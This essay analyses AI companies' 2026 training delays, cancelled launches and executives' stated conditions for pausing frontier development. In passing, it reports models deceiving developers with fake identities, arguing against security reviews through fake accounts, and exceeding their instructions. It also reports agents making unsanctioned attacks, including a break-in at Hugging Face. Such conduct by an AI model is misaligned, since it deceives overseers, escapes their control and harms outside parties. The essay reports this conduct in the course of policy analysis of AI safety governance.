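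Anthropic made Claude Fable 5 generally available on 9 June. The Next Web describes it as a version of Mythos with guardrails that block high-risk requests in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Anthropic continued to limit the version without cyber safeguards to selected partners.

*I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei said in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back for four months for safety. That figure is hard to match to the public dates. Fable 5 came out nine weeks after the announcement and fifteen weeks after Anthropic's staff first had an early version. Even fifteen weeks overstates the delay if Anthropic would have spent some of that time preparing a launch anyway.

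The end of the restriction also has two possible explanations. Anthropic filed confidentially for its stock market listing on 1 June, and eight days later it released a model that, according to The Next Web, topped every major benchmark. Perhaps the guardrails were ready by then, or perhaps Anthropic wanted to release a strong product before it sold shares, or both. If Anthropic had published in April what the guardrails had to achieve, outsiders could have checked whether they achieved it.

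### The next model, postponed to January

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pre-training of its next model "by at least six weeks, from November to January". This looks like the most expensive of Anthropic's stops. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a LessWrong post by StanislavKrym (2026), quotes the relevant passage. Anthropic had recently decided that training its next generation of models would require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". Amodei wrote that the main purpose of the delay was to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision.

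Amodei described a later start. He did not suggest that Anthropic had interrupted a run or stopped improving its existing models. Some accounts nonetheless describe a halt to work in progress. Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts*, wrote that Anthropic had "paused the development" of the model, and the title of the LessWrong post describes pre-training as "paused".

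Anthropic had declared its threshold for automated research met on 10 November, but the other conditions that would have required it to delay don't seem to have been satisfied. The delay resembles the 2023 policy, under which Anthropic couldn't train a more dangerous model until its security was ready. In 2023, however, Anthropic published the standard first. This time, it announced the higher standard and the delay together, and it didn't say how anyone could tell when it had met the standard. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

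Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is less impressive compared with Anthropic's own pace. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) cites an estimate by METR that Anthropic is improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If all progress at Anthropic stopped for six weeks and then continued at the doubled rate for the other 46 weeks of the year, the company would still make as much progress as in 92 weeks at the old rate, or 77 percent more than in a full year at that rate. The real loss is probably smaller, because other work continues during the delay.

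Anthropic may also have lost little ground to its closest rival by delaying. Deutscher reports that, on the same day, Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI had taken a similar step with its next flagship model.

A commenter on the LessWrong post asked whether the delay might be "safety-washing", since Anthropic could have just finished pre-training one set of models and planned to spend the next six weeks on post-training anyway. Someone replied that an employee would blow the whistle on a fake delay after such a public statement. That is somewhat reassuring, but the employee would have to know the original schedule and be willing to take the risk. The outside evaluators Anthropic has begun to embed in the company may be better placed to check, if they can see how it plans to use its chips.

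Anthropic's other measures make it less likely that the delay is just for appearances. Constantin reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff from its core capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capabilities leads. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, which has delayed some launches.

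### The two delays Kolter described

The public knows that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has used its power to delay models mainly because its chair, Zico Kolter, testified about it in Musk v. Altman. Not For Private Gain quotes him as saying that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay". Many other times, its requests for more information before its final review had also ended up delaying a model. Kolter said that nobody had pushed back.

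His testimony is decent evidence that the committee does more than approve what management sends it. The lack of pushback could mean that OpenAI's managers respect the committee, or that the committee asked only for short delays that cost the company little.

Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether a published condition required either delay, because Kolter's quoted testimony gives no dates, models or reasons. The Preparedness Framework already prohibited release if the committee found that a model at the High level lacked adequate safeguards, but it probably didn't require a delay if members only wanted another week to read the test results. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to explain when and how the committee has used its authority. It also found no public evidence that the committee, whose members all serve part-time, has any dedicated staff. A part-time committee without dedicated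 staff can delay a model when the company shows it something worrying, but it may struggle to find problems that the company has missed.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) summarises the reasons given by Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. The model had scored poorly on alignment tests. It was more likely than earlier models to deceive and to exceed its instructions to complete a task. OpenAI said it would build future versions of GPT-6 on the same base model while it worked on these failings. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

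The Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, not for scores on alignment tests. Arguably, it still required OpenAI to hold the model back. GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, and its successor was presumably at least as capable. At that level, safeguards must sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm, which is harder if the model deceives people and ignores limits. But according to Jackson, Jain's reasons were the test results themselves, so OpenAI seems to have applied an alignment standard it hadn't published.

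OpenAI has published the kinds of tests it uses. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), released with the previous model, has sections on whether the model respects warnings and automatic reviews of its actions, whether it deceives users about its coding work, and what it does when a search tool is broken. Scores for GPT-6.1 on the same tests would let outsiders see how much worse it was, but OpenAI usually publishes such scores when it launches a model, and it cancelled this launch.

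The lack of a public standard matters because the model already on sale had problems too. On the day the news broke, the AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. According to Jackson, it created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, though the institute's Robert Kirk said its reasoning was uncertain and that it also attacked targets it had described as real. GPT-6.1 may have been much worse, but without its scores or a pass mark, outsiders can't tell why OpenAI shelved it and kept selling Astra.

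Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision but shouldn't have been the one to make it. He points out that OpenAI had repeatedly failed to contain its models, and that it seemingly took weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data. He also worries that companies trying to catch up have strong reasons to ignore the same warning signs. He proposes that governments assess models and decide which are safe enough to release.

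### How much these stops count for

These episodes offer some support for the view that written triggers matter less than people assume, because developers stop when they are worried. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI repeatedly stopped or delayed something, mostly without being required to. Nobody had written a threshold for several of the problems, such as reward hacking, badly isolated tests and a model that deceived people more than its predecessor did. A company that relied only on its published triggers would not have acted on them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, claims that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or a large part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, partly agrees. He thinks that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't,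 and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways that aren't obvious.

Counting stops gives an incomplete picture because companies rarely announce when they considered stopping and decided against it. The Hugging Face incident revealed one such decision. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity by its agents to a cyber evaluation on 27 June but advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed cyber evaluations three days later, and the agents went on to break into Hugging Face. A simple written rule, such as ending any evaluation in which a model gets unauthorised internet access, might have prevented the attack, because it would have applied even though the people involved weren't worried enough to stop.

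Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that the summer's pauses were a good first step, but he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". He also thought companies should use the extra time to build serious preventive controls, which still seemed to be missing. Roon, a pseudonymous commentator on AI, welcomed the pauses too, but hoped that next time companies would act before losing control of a model. Anthropic did so in November, when it delayed without an incident prompting it. The delay still wasn't the kind of pacing Adler wanted, because nobody outside the company could have predicted it and few people can verify it.

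Predictability has practical value. If OpenAI had published a pass mark for its alignment tests, its researchers would have known what GPT-6.1 had to achieve, a rival could have adopted the same mark, and a regulator could have asked for the scores. Anthropic's new 14-day wait before using a frontier model in research on its successors is a small step toward predictability, because it applies to every such model, whether or not it has raised concerns.

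The evidence that these stops were timed to suit commercial interests is mixed. Nolan notes that both companies paused training while preparing to sell shares, and suggests that they were competing to look attentive to safety without slowing down enough to lose customers. Amodei announced the November delay eleven days after Anthropic's listing, and the share price rose 15.9 percent that day. Other news may have caused the rise, but investors didn't treat the six-week delay as a disaster. Amodei called the decision recent but gave no date, so the announcement doesn't show whether Anthropic made it before or after selling the shares.

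The cancelled launch of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence against a commercial motive. The news came out the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, an awkward time to cancel a product, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. Jackson expected people to say that OpenAI had cancelled the launch to make its technology sound powerful, but he pointed to signs that investors were reacting badly to talk of unsafe models.

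The stops look mostly sincere and small. They show that Anthropic and OpenAI will accept delays of days or weeks, and that OpenAI will give up a planned release when it can build another version from the same base. They are much weaker evidence that either company would stop for long enough that a rival would overtake it, because neither has had to. One of the LessWrong commenters expected Amodei not to fake a pause, because he would gain very little compared with the trust he would lose, but made an exception for the last few months before superintelligence. Both the gain and the danger from continuing would be greatest in those months, so a promise that outsiders can check would be more useful then than a record of voluntary delays.

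## What executives have said would make them halt

Executives have also stated stopping conditions in interviews, on panels and on social media, usually in a sentence or two. Their main remarks of 2026 name five triggers:

| Trigger | Who named it | What an outsider could observe |
|---|---|---|
| A dangerous capability | Sam Altman, July | What released models can do, but not whether society is ready for it |
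| Loss of control | Mustafa Suleyman, November | Incidents that become public, but not whether a model can be aligned |
| Safety work falling behind | Altman, August | Very little, since most of the evidence is inside the company |
| Rivals agreeing to stop | Demis Hassabis, January; Dario Amodei, December | A public agreement, and inspections if it has them |
| A government order | Amodei, November | The order, if the government publishes it |

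The triggers that are easiest to observe are mostly unlikely to occur soon. Everyone would hear about a worldwide agreement to stop, for example, but Amodei himself doesn't expect one. Another trigger, safety work falling behind, could occur at any company this month without the public ever finding out.

### Suleyman on models that nobody can align

"If we can't align it, we should not build it," said Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI model development, as quoted in International Business Times' *Microsoft AI chief* (2026). He added that "we should stop entirely" in that case, because the goal is to improve human wellbeing. He was speaking to Axios' Ina Fried on 30 November, according to The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026).

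Whether the condition has been met depends on what "can't" means. If it means that nobody has yet managed to align such a model, the condition may already be met, judging by what Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist said about alignment in August and September. If it means that nobody ever will, the condition is almost impossible to meet, because no experiment could establish that. International Business Times paraphrases Suleyman as saying that companies should stop building models they aren't sure they can control, which is a much stricter rule than the one in the quotation because doubt alone would be enough to stop a project.

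It's also unclear whether Suleyman's "we" means Microsoft or everyone. Microsoft's written policy promises to pause development if the company finds a risk it can't sufficiently reduce, so his remark has more formal backing than most executives' remarks. But the policy relies on tests for dangerous abilities and includes none for alignment.

Earlier in November, Suleyman had called AI that improves AI a dangerous capability, which is a danger that is easier to measure, and said he was "really, really nervous". Abhijith M B (2026) objects in *Really, really nervous* that Microsoft was still racing to the frontier and adding AI agents to Windows. Suleyman doesn't seem to have said that Microsoft would stop if its models gained this ability, so he hadn't broken a promise. Such a promise might soon have mattered, since on 10 November Anthropic declared its own threshold for automated research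 met.

One of his proposals would make some triggers easier to check. According to Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief*, he said in September that "now's the time" for the top labs to coordinate on safety, which would involve telling third parties how capable their models are. Those third parties could then see when a model crossed a capability threshold, but would still have to judge whether anyone could control it.

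### Did OpenAI "always" say it would act?

On 18 August, as OpenAI disclosed its training pause, Altman explained the decision on X, writing that the company had "always said we would take action" if it felt that capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment".

The written record partly supports him, since the Charter and the Preparedness Framework both contain stopping conditions. But the Charter's condition is triggered by a rival's progress and the framework's by a model's level of ability. Neither depends on how fast OpenAI's capabilities work is moving relative to its safety work. Under the framework, safety work could fall further behind every month without requiring a halt, as long as no model came near the Critical threshold.

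Altman himself had raised a different problem a few weeks earlier. In late July he told reporters on Capitol Hill that he had discussed "the need to pace it as the models get more capable" with White House officials, Axios reported. On the podcast *Invest Like the Best* he said developers might have to slow down to allow time "for society to harden around some of these new capability levels".

In July, Altman's condition for stopping was that society wasn't ready for what the models could do, while in August it was that OpenAI couldn't keep its models safe and aligned. A company could solve one of these problems without solving the other. For example, a model that follows its instructions perfectly and is very good at breaking into computers may be well aligned, but hospitals running old software still wouldn't be ready for criminals to have it. Altman may have meant to add the second condition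 rather than replace the first, but he never explained how the two fit together.

Sam Altman became firmer about pacing AI over the summer. In July he said developers "may have to" do it. On 12 September he wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). The day before, he had told Fortune that OpenAI wouldn't go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reports his view that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves. He did not say in any of these remarks that OpenAI would stop, or how far safety would have to fall behind before it did.

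It's hard to see how anyone could measure whether safety has kept up with capabilities. Suppose OpenAI's monitors used to miss 20 percent of a model's attempts at sabotage and now miss 10 percent, while a newer model can do twice as much damage with each attempt. If both models make the same number of attempts, the expected damage is the same (0.2 × 1 = 0.1 × 2). One manager could say that safety had improved enormously, and another that it had only just kept up. If the newer model can do three times the damage, safety has fallen behind, but only someone with good estimates of both the miss rate and the damage per attempt would know.

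Even so, Altman's August remark was a better guide to OpenAI's next move than its written policy. In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over poor results on alignment tests, which the framework alone gave little reason to expect.

### The hunger strikes and the answer at Davos

In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, who leads the group Stop AI, went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices and delivered a letter asking Amodei for an immediate halt to frontier development. Another activist, Michael Trazzi, fasted outside Google DeepMind's offices in London that month. He asked Hassabis, then its chief executive, to state publicly that the company would halt frontier development if all the other major AI companies agreed to do the same.

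Particle News' *Hunger strikes at Anthropic and DeepMind push for coordinated pause* describes Trazzi's request as covering new model releases. That would be a much smaller commitment than a pause that also stopped training. Neither company immediately responded to requests for comment.

A pledge like the one Trazzi wanted requires almost nothing of a company until its rivals join. Whether such pledges would stop anyone depends on what counts as agreeing. If a conditional pledge counts, every company's condition is met once the last company makes one, and all of them have to halt. If each company instead waits for the others to commit unconditionally, they can all make the same pledge and continue indefinitely.

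A critic of the hunger strikes thought it extremely unlikely that all the other companies would agree unless the US government told them to. The critic argued that the pledge would therefore only communicate the company's position, and that protesters would do better to ask executives to call for the government to stop everyone. The critic is probably right about the odds, but communicating a position could still be useful, because a government would find it easier to impose a pause on companies that had already said they would accept one.

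Hassabis came closest to answering at Davos in January 2026, when Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked him to suppose that every other large AI developer, in any country, would agree to stop building bigger models for a while so that regulation and society could catch up. "Would you advocate for that?" she asked. "I think so," he replied, in an exchange that *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces from Robert Wright's newsletter. He added that he had always dreamed of developers collaborating scientifically as AGI drew near.

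This falls well short of what Trazzi had asked for. Hassabis said he would probably advocate a pause, not that Google DeepMind would join it. His condition also covers every big AI company in the world, so it would not be met if any one of them refused. Still, few heads of frontier companies have answered a hypothetical question about stopping so directly, and he did so in public, before the summer's security incidents in the sector had made such talk popular.

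The answer doesn't seem to have changed Google DeepMind's policy. The version of its safety framework released three months later contains no promise to pause if others do. Fortune reported that Hassabis stepped down as chief executive in August. He still chairs Google DeepMind and is Alphabet's chief scientist, so his opinion matters, but his successor may not have adopted it. His comments on 12 September were consistent with what he said at Davos but no more specific. He wrote that Amodei's call for a slower pace pointed towards "the right path forward" and that "the details need working through".

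Trazzi considers the strike worthwhile. In *The hunger strike to stop the AI race*, which introduces his documentary about it, he writes that some DeepMind employees supported it. Later protests had broader aims. About two dozen people rallied outside a San Francisco technology conference on 17 September 2026, according to *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026). In October, protesters gathered at OpenAI's headquarters as part of a nationwide action. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) reported that they wanted a freeze on rapid AI development and regulation by Congress. The critic of the hunger strikes had recommended roughly the same thing.

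### Amodei on a pause that includes China

Amodei has described the agreement he would need in more detail than Hassabis did. In early December 2026 he wrote on X that neither Anthropic nor the American AI industry should pause unilaterally, but that they should join a truly global and verifiable pause if it included China. The Russian news agency ПРАЙМ published a long extract from the post in translation in *США не должны приостанавливать работу над ИИ, заявил глава Anthropic* (2026).

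News outlets differ on how firmly Amodei supported a pause. Betz reported in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (2026) that he supports one only if it includes a verifiable freeze with China. EconoTimes gave a weaker version in *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026), that a temporary halt "could be worth considering" if other major countries joined. In the Russian extract he gives a plain yes, which makes the stronger version more likely.

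He also thought such a pause was extremely unlikely, especially a lasting one. He expected a few agreements, such as hotlines for incidents and a ban on the most frightening military uses of AI, including biological weapons. Beyond that, each side would slow its own work, and the United States would restrict China's supply of chips and stop the theft of American technology. In an optimistic scenario, he thought these measures might provide one or two more years for safety work, compared with the six weeks by which Anthropic had just delayed its next model.

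By December 2026, Amodei wanted a full pause only if China took part. His position on stopping alone had barely changed since February, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. The larger change was from Anthropic's 2023 policy, under which the decision to pause mostly didn't depend on what rivals were doing.

He became much more willing to slow down during the year. In September he told CBS that AI's exponential growth was a warning sign, but added, "It doesn't mean we need to panic today" (The News International's *Why is Anthropic's own CEO calling for a pause?* (2026)). In an essay on 30 November he called stopping or pausing AI "infeasible" but wanted developers to "slow down enough to navigate it safely". A week later he said yes to a global pause. These statements are compatible if he would accept a pause but doesn't expect anyone to be able to arrange one.

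The Chinese government has given Amodei little reason to expect an agreement. In September its foreign ministry dismissed his warning about the dangers of Chinese AI as "fearmongering", according to Associated Press' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The chip restrictions he prefers may also make the agreement he says he would join less likely. They could lengthen the American lead and give US companies more time to be careful, but they could also persuade Beijing that talk of a pause is a way to keep China behind. Supporters of the restrictions could reply that a country with less hope of winning the race has more reason to agree to end it. Nobody has shown which effect is larger, and whether Amodei's condition could ever be met largely depends on that.

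Amodei also said in November that he wanted the US government to have the power to halt the development of advanced AI systems temporarily for safety reasons, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic delays its next AI model* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. A published order would be the clearest trigger, because the company wouldn't have to decide for itself whether to stop. Asking for this power doesn't promise much, since companies have to obey lawful orders anyway, but it is unusual for a chief executive to ask for a power that could shut down his own training runs.

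This is slightly hard to reconcile with his December post. If the US government used the power on every American developer while China continued, that would be the unilateral pause he opposes. He presumably has in mind short halts to particular systems that look dangerous, but he would need to say how long a halt could last before it became the kind of pause he rejects.

### Musk and Zuckerberg

An hour after Amodei published his September essay, Musk quoted it on X and wrote, "Dario is right." Berkowitz calls this a shock, because Musk had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. But Musk had signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, which asked for a six-month pause, and he announced xAI less than four months later. His endorsement is therefore a poor guide to what his company will do, and he attached no condition that anyone could hold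 him to.

Zuckerberg seems to have said even less about stopping. Holmes, in *Is Anthropic Making Claude Too Human to Control?*, mentions Zuckerberg's "subtle disagreement" with the September calls to slow down. Meta's written policy is a better source on this subject than his statements, because it limits when the company may continue developing a critical model.

### What a remark commits a company to

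An executive's remark places almost no formal obligation on the company. California can fine a large developer for breaking its published safety framework, but a chief executive's answer on a panel isn't part of that framework. An executive doesn't need the board's approval to make such a remark or to contradict it later. Anthropic is now a listed company, so Amodei has to be careful not to mislead investors, but it would be very hard to prove that he misled them about what Anthropic should do in a situation he considers extremely unlikely.

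Executives had other reasons to sound cautious in September. Berkowitz noted that the midterm elections were 51 days away, that members of Congress wanted to act, and that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* (Umoh, 2026) points out that the same people who admit AI could be catastrophic are racing to make it more powerful. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture".

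Eleven weeks after his essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model, and OpenAI's leaders said they had taken a similar step. No law required either delay. Both were short, but Sacks had predicted that the companies would not slow down at all if their talk of doing so was insincere. Amodei also promised in September to bring in outside evaluators, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (2026), and Anthropic has since begun to embed them.

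Executives can also disclose things in remarks before their companies publish them. Altman said in July that the Hugging Face break-in had forced OpenAI to pause training, about three weeks before the company published an account of the pause. Leaders also seem to care about appearing consistent. Altman justified the August slowdown by appealing to what OpenAI had "always said", which suggests that its earlier statements made the decision easier to defend to staff and investors, even if the record was less consistent than he implied.

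These remarks seem to be fairly good evidence of what currently worries an executive, but poor evidence of what the company would give up. Interviewers could learn more by asking narrower questions. Chang got a usable answer from Hassabis because she specified the condition and asked for a yes or no, though she asked whether he would advocate a pause, not whether his company would join one. Interviewers could ask Altman which result on which alignment test would make him stop a training run. They could ask Amodei what inspections of Chinese data centres he would accept as verification, and how soon after that Anthropic would stop its own training.

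## Offers to slow down if rivals do the same

Between June and November 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and some of their leaders also put offers to slow down in writing. Most of the offers depend on other developers joining in, but the terms vary a good deal:

| Offer | Who must join | What someone must verify | What would slow or stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 4 June | Well-funded developers at or near the frontier, in several countries | That the others have really slowed or stopped | Frontier development |
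| OpenAI, 8 June | The leading AI projects, through an international organisation | Not specified | Frontier development |
| Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, 6 September | Nobody at first, then other developers and governments | That developers meet formal safety standards | Further scaling |
| Dario Amodei, September and November | Companies in democracies, then authoritarian governments | Safety practices, through evaluators inside each company | The rate of progress, but not training as such |
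| OpenAI, 30 November | All frontier developers | That safeguards are sufficient at each capability threshold | Progress past the next threshold |

### Anthropic's June report

The first offer comes near the end of Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a report on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs and builds its own successor. Anthropic said this hadn't happened and might never happen, but could come sooner than most institutions were ready for. By May, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic added to its codebase. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, although Anthropic thought this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity.

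Anthropic wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if two conditions were met. First, there would have to be systems that let developers check whether others around the world had stopped or slowed, and that kept a bad actor from using the slowdown to secretly get ahead. Second, other developers at or near the frontier would have to verifiably slow down.

Anthropic states an expectation rather than a promise, so it could carry on after rivals met both conditions without breaking its word. The wording also lets it choose the milder option of slowing down, and training its next model 5 percent more slowly would count.

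Anthropic doesn't say how near the frontier a developer has to be to count. If an agreement covered only companies within three months of the leader, fewer companies would need persuading, but one that was four months behind could overtake them all during a six-month pause. Including everyone within a year of the leader would mostly solve that problem, but it would let many more companies prevent a pause by refusing to join.

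Anthropic acknowledged that a credible pause has to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates", but it specified none of these. It also expected verification to be unusually difficult because training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, their inputs have many other uses, and a developer that secretly continued could take the lead. Anthropic cited the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, a 1987 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, as evidence that countries can verify such promises, but added that such arrangements took decades to build. The Council on Foreign Relations called the proposal "an extremely complex process of AI arms control".

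Anthropic also said it would do research on verification and help build the systems a pause would need. This is the only part of the offer that requires Anthropic to act before its rivals do.

### OpenAI's June plan and the employees' statement

Four days later OpenAI published its own plan. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote that an international organisation should ultimately help coordinate the leading AI projects and should make coordinated action possible, "including slowing frontier development when needed", so that safety work and society could keep up.

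Altman and Pachocki's statement isn't really a stopping condition. They didn't say that OpenAI would slow down if others did, or what it would do before the organisation existed. They also didn't say who would decide that a slowdown was needed, or on what evidence. Anthropic's "we expect that we would" is cautious, but it does describe what Anthropic itself expects to do.

The first of the three main goals in the same post is to build an automated AI researcher. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* found the call for a possible slowdown somewhat at odds with OpenAI's goals. Altman and Pachocki argued that alignment is itself a hard research problem and that people need AI's help to make fast progress on it. That's a reasonable argument, but an AI that can do alignment research can probably also find ways to make models more capable. An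 international body that wanted to slow only capabilities research would have to know what each company was using its automated researchers for, which is much harder to check than how many chips it owns.

*Pacing the Frontier*, the July statement by employees, is closer to a request than an offer, because employees can't commit their companies to stopping. The statement probably made it easier for executives to make offers by showing them that many of their own staff were worried about the race. Amodei used its title phrase for his September essay, which linked to the statement.

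### Pachocki's essay

Pachocki went further in his own essay in September. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI will unilaterally withhold further scaling "as needed", but it can't solve the problem alone and also needs international coordination to enforce formal safety standards. According to 杨's Chinese news report on the essay, *AI面临失控？*, Pachocki hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become normal practice until developers had shared standards.

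Under Anthropic's June offer, rivals have to slow down before Anthropic does anything. The essay by Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, is more demanding because OpenAI would show restraint first and the shared rules would come later. But the phrase "as needed" leaves the decision with OpenAI, and the essay doesn't bind the company, even though Altman shared it.

Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, pointed out that on the day the essay appeared, OpenAI reported that its AI agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day worked by a person. *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (虎嗅网, 2026), a Chinese opinion piece, makes a sharper criticism. It notes that Pachocki gave the need for defences against other AI systems as the strongest reason to keep training smarter models quickly. It argues that if a company says both that it must be the fastest and that everyone should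 slow down, only the first will ever happen. This is a little unfair to Pachocki, who added that the need for defences mustn't become an excuse for recklessness. But a company can always find a rival to defend against, so it would always have this reason to continue.

### Amodei's two essays

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, divided the problem into three steps, which developers and governments needn't take in order:

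1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and promises. Anthropic committed to this whatever its rivals did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

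In June Anthropic said it would slow down or pause only if the other developers near the frontier did too. In September Amodei wanted companies in democracies to start without China, but he asked for less than a pause, writing that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

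His timetable may explain the change. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of AI agents as badly behaved as the ones that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet. A verification system that takes decades to build would come far too late to prevent that, but a company can let evaluators in within weeks.

By November Amodei wanted a federal law, which would compel American rivals to join. He proposed five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Constantin reported that companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally.

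The speed limit is the most concrete of these. It would require every company to wait, as Anthropic now does, before using a new model to improve later ones. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic's own is 14 days and may be lengthened by the company.

If each new model can be built only with the help of the one before, a 14-day wait would allow at most 26 generations a year, even if training took no time. A 60-day wait would allow six, and a 90-day wait four. If training a generation takes 120 days, the 14-day wait adds 12 percent to the cycle and the 90-day wait adds 75 percent. The true effect would be smaller, because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait. Anthropic's rule therefore hardly slows development at today's pace, but it would stop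 a runaway process in which each model built the next within hours.

Anthropic will wait 14 days by itself, and its chief executive would accept 60 to 90 days if everyone had to wait. The difference also gives a rough idea of how much rivals matter to the company.

Amodei's November essay also contains a stopping condition that doesn't mention rivals. He wrote that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and added in brackets that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The condition depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe, which nobody outside the company could observe, and he didn't say what evidence would change their minds. It also seems to conflict with his view that Anthropic shouldn't pause alone. If careless rivals would carry on after Anthropic stopped, they would presumably do so whatever Anthropic believed. He could answer that a careful developer has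 a reason to stay in the race only while its care makes a difference, which it wouldn't if nobody could build AI safely.

### OpenAI's November call for limits

On the day Amodei published his second essay, Altman and Brockman proposed that shared standards set "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and people become more capable, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*. Altman and Brockman wanted limits because people might be unable to control something vastly beyond their understanding, even if its makers had aligned it perfectly.

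The writer Stephen Downes, commenting on the OpenAI post, called it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. He has a point, because a limit that rises with the developers' confidence will stop them only if someone else measures that confidence. But the second principle puts the burden of proof on the developer, as OpenAI's September proposal for safety cases did.

Somebody would still have to set the thresholds. Downes reports that OpenAI refers to perplexity as a standard for measuring progress. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, and a perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely options. One advantage of using it as a trigger is that an outside auditor could calculate it. But it is a poor guide to what a model can do after reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at hacking without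 making it better at predicting text. A company near the limit could therefore put more of its computing into reinforcement learning. In September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* had called for common measurements and protocols for reporting incidents, and any agreement of this kind would need both.

Altman and Brockman, like Amodei, also stated a condition that doesn't depend on what rivals do. They would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gave up humanity's control over its future, and they called this a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make. But OpenAI would probably decide for itself whether a particular system gave up that control.

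Shortly before these last two proposals, Leicht (2026) argued in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that the trouble with pacing is that "no one knows what that means" or how anyone would enforce it. He still expects governments to attempt it eventually, and worries that they'll adopt a flawed version if nobody has worked out a better one. Amodei's waiting period partly addresses his objection because a regulator could write it into a rule, but most of the other proposals don't.

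### When slowing pays

Whether a developer would accept an offer like these depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to slow down, and on what it could gain by racing alone. Suppose two developers each choose between slowing and racing. These are the payoffs to one of them, including whatever value it puts on avoiding a catastrophe:

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer slows | 4 | 0 |
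| Developer races | 3 | 2 |

If the rival slows with probability q, slowing yields 4q on average and racing yields 3q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + q. Slowing is therefore better when q is above two thirds. A developer that gives its rival a 60 percent chance of slowing will race, because racing yields 2.6 and slowing 2.4. At 70 percent it will slow, because slowing yields 2.8 and racing 2.7.

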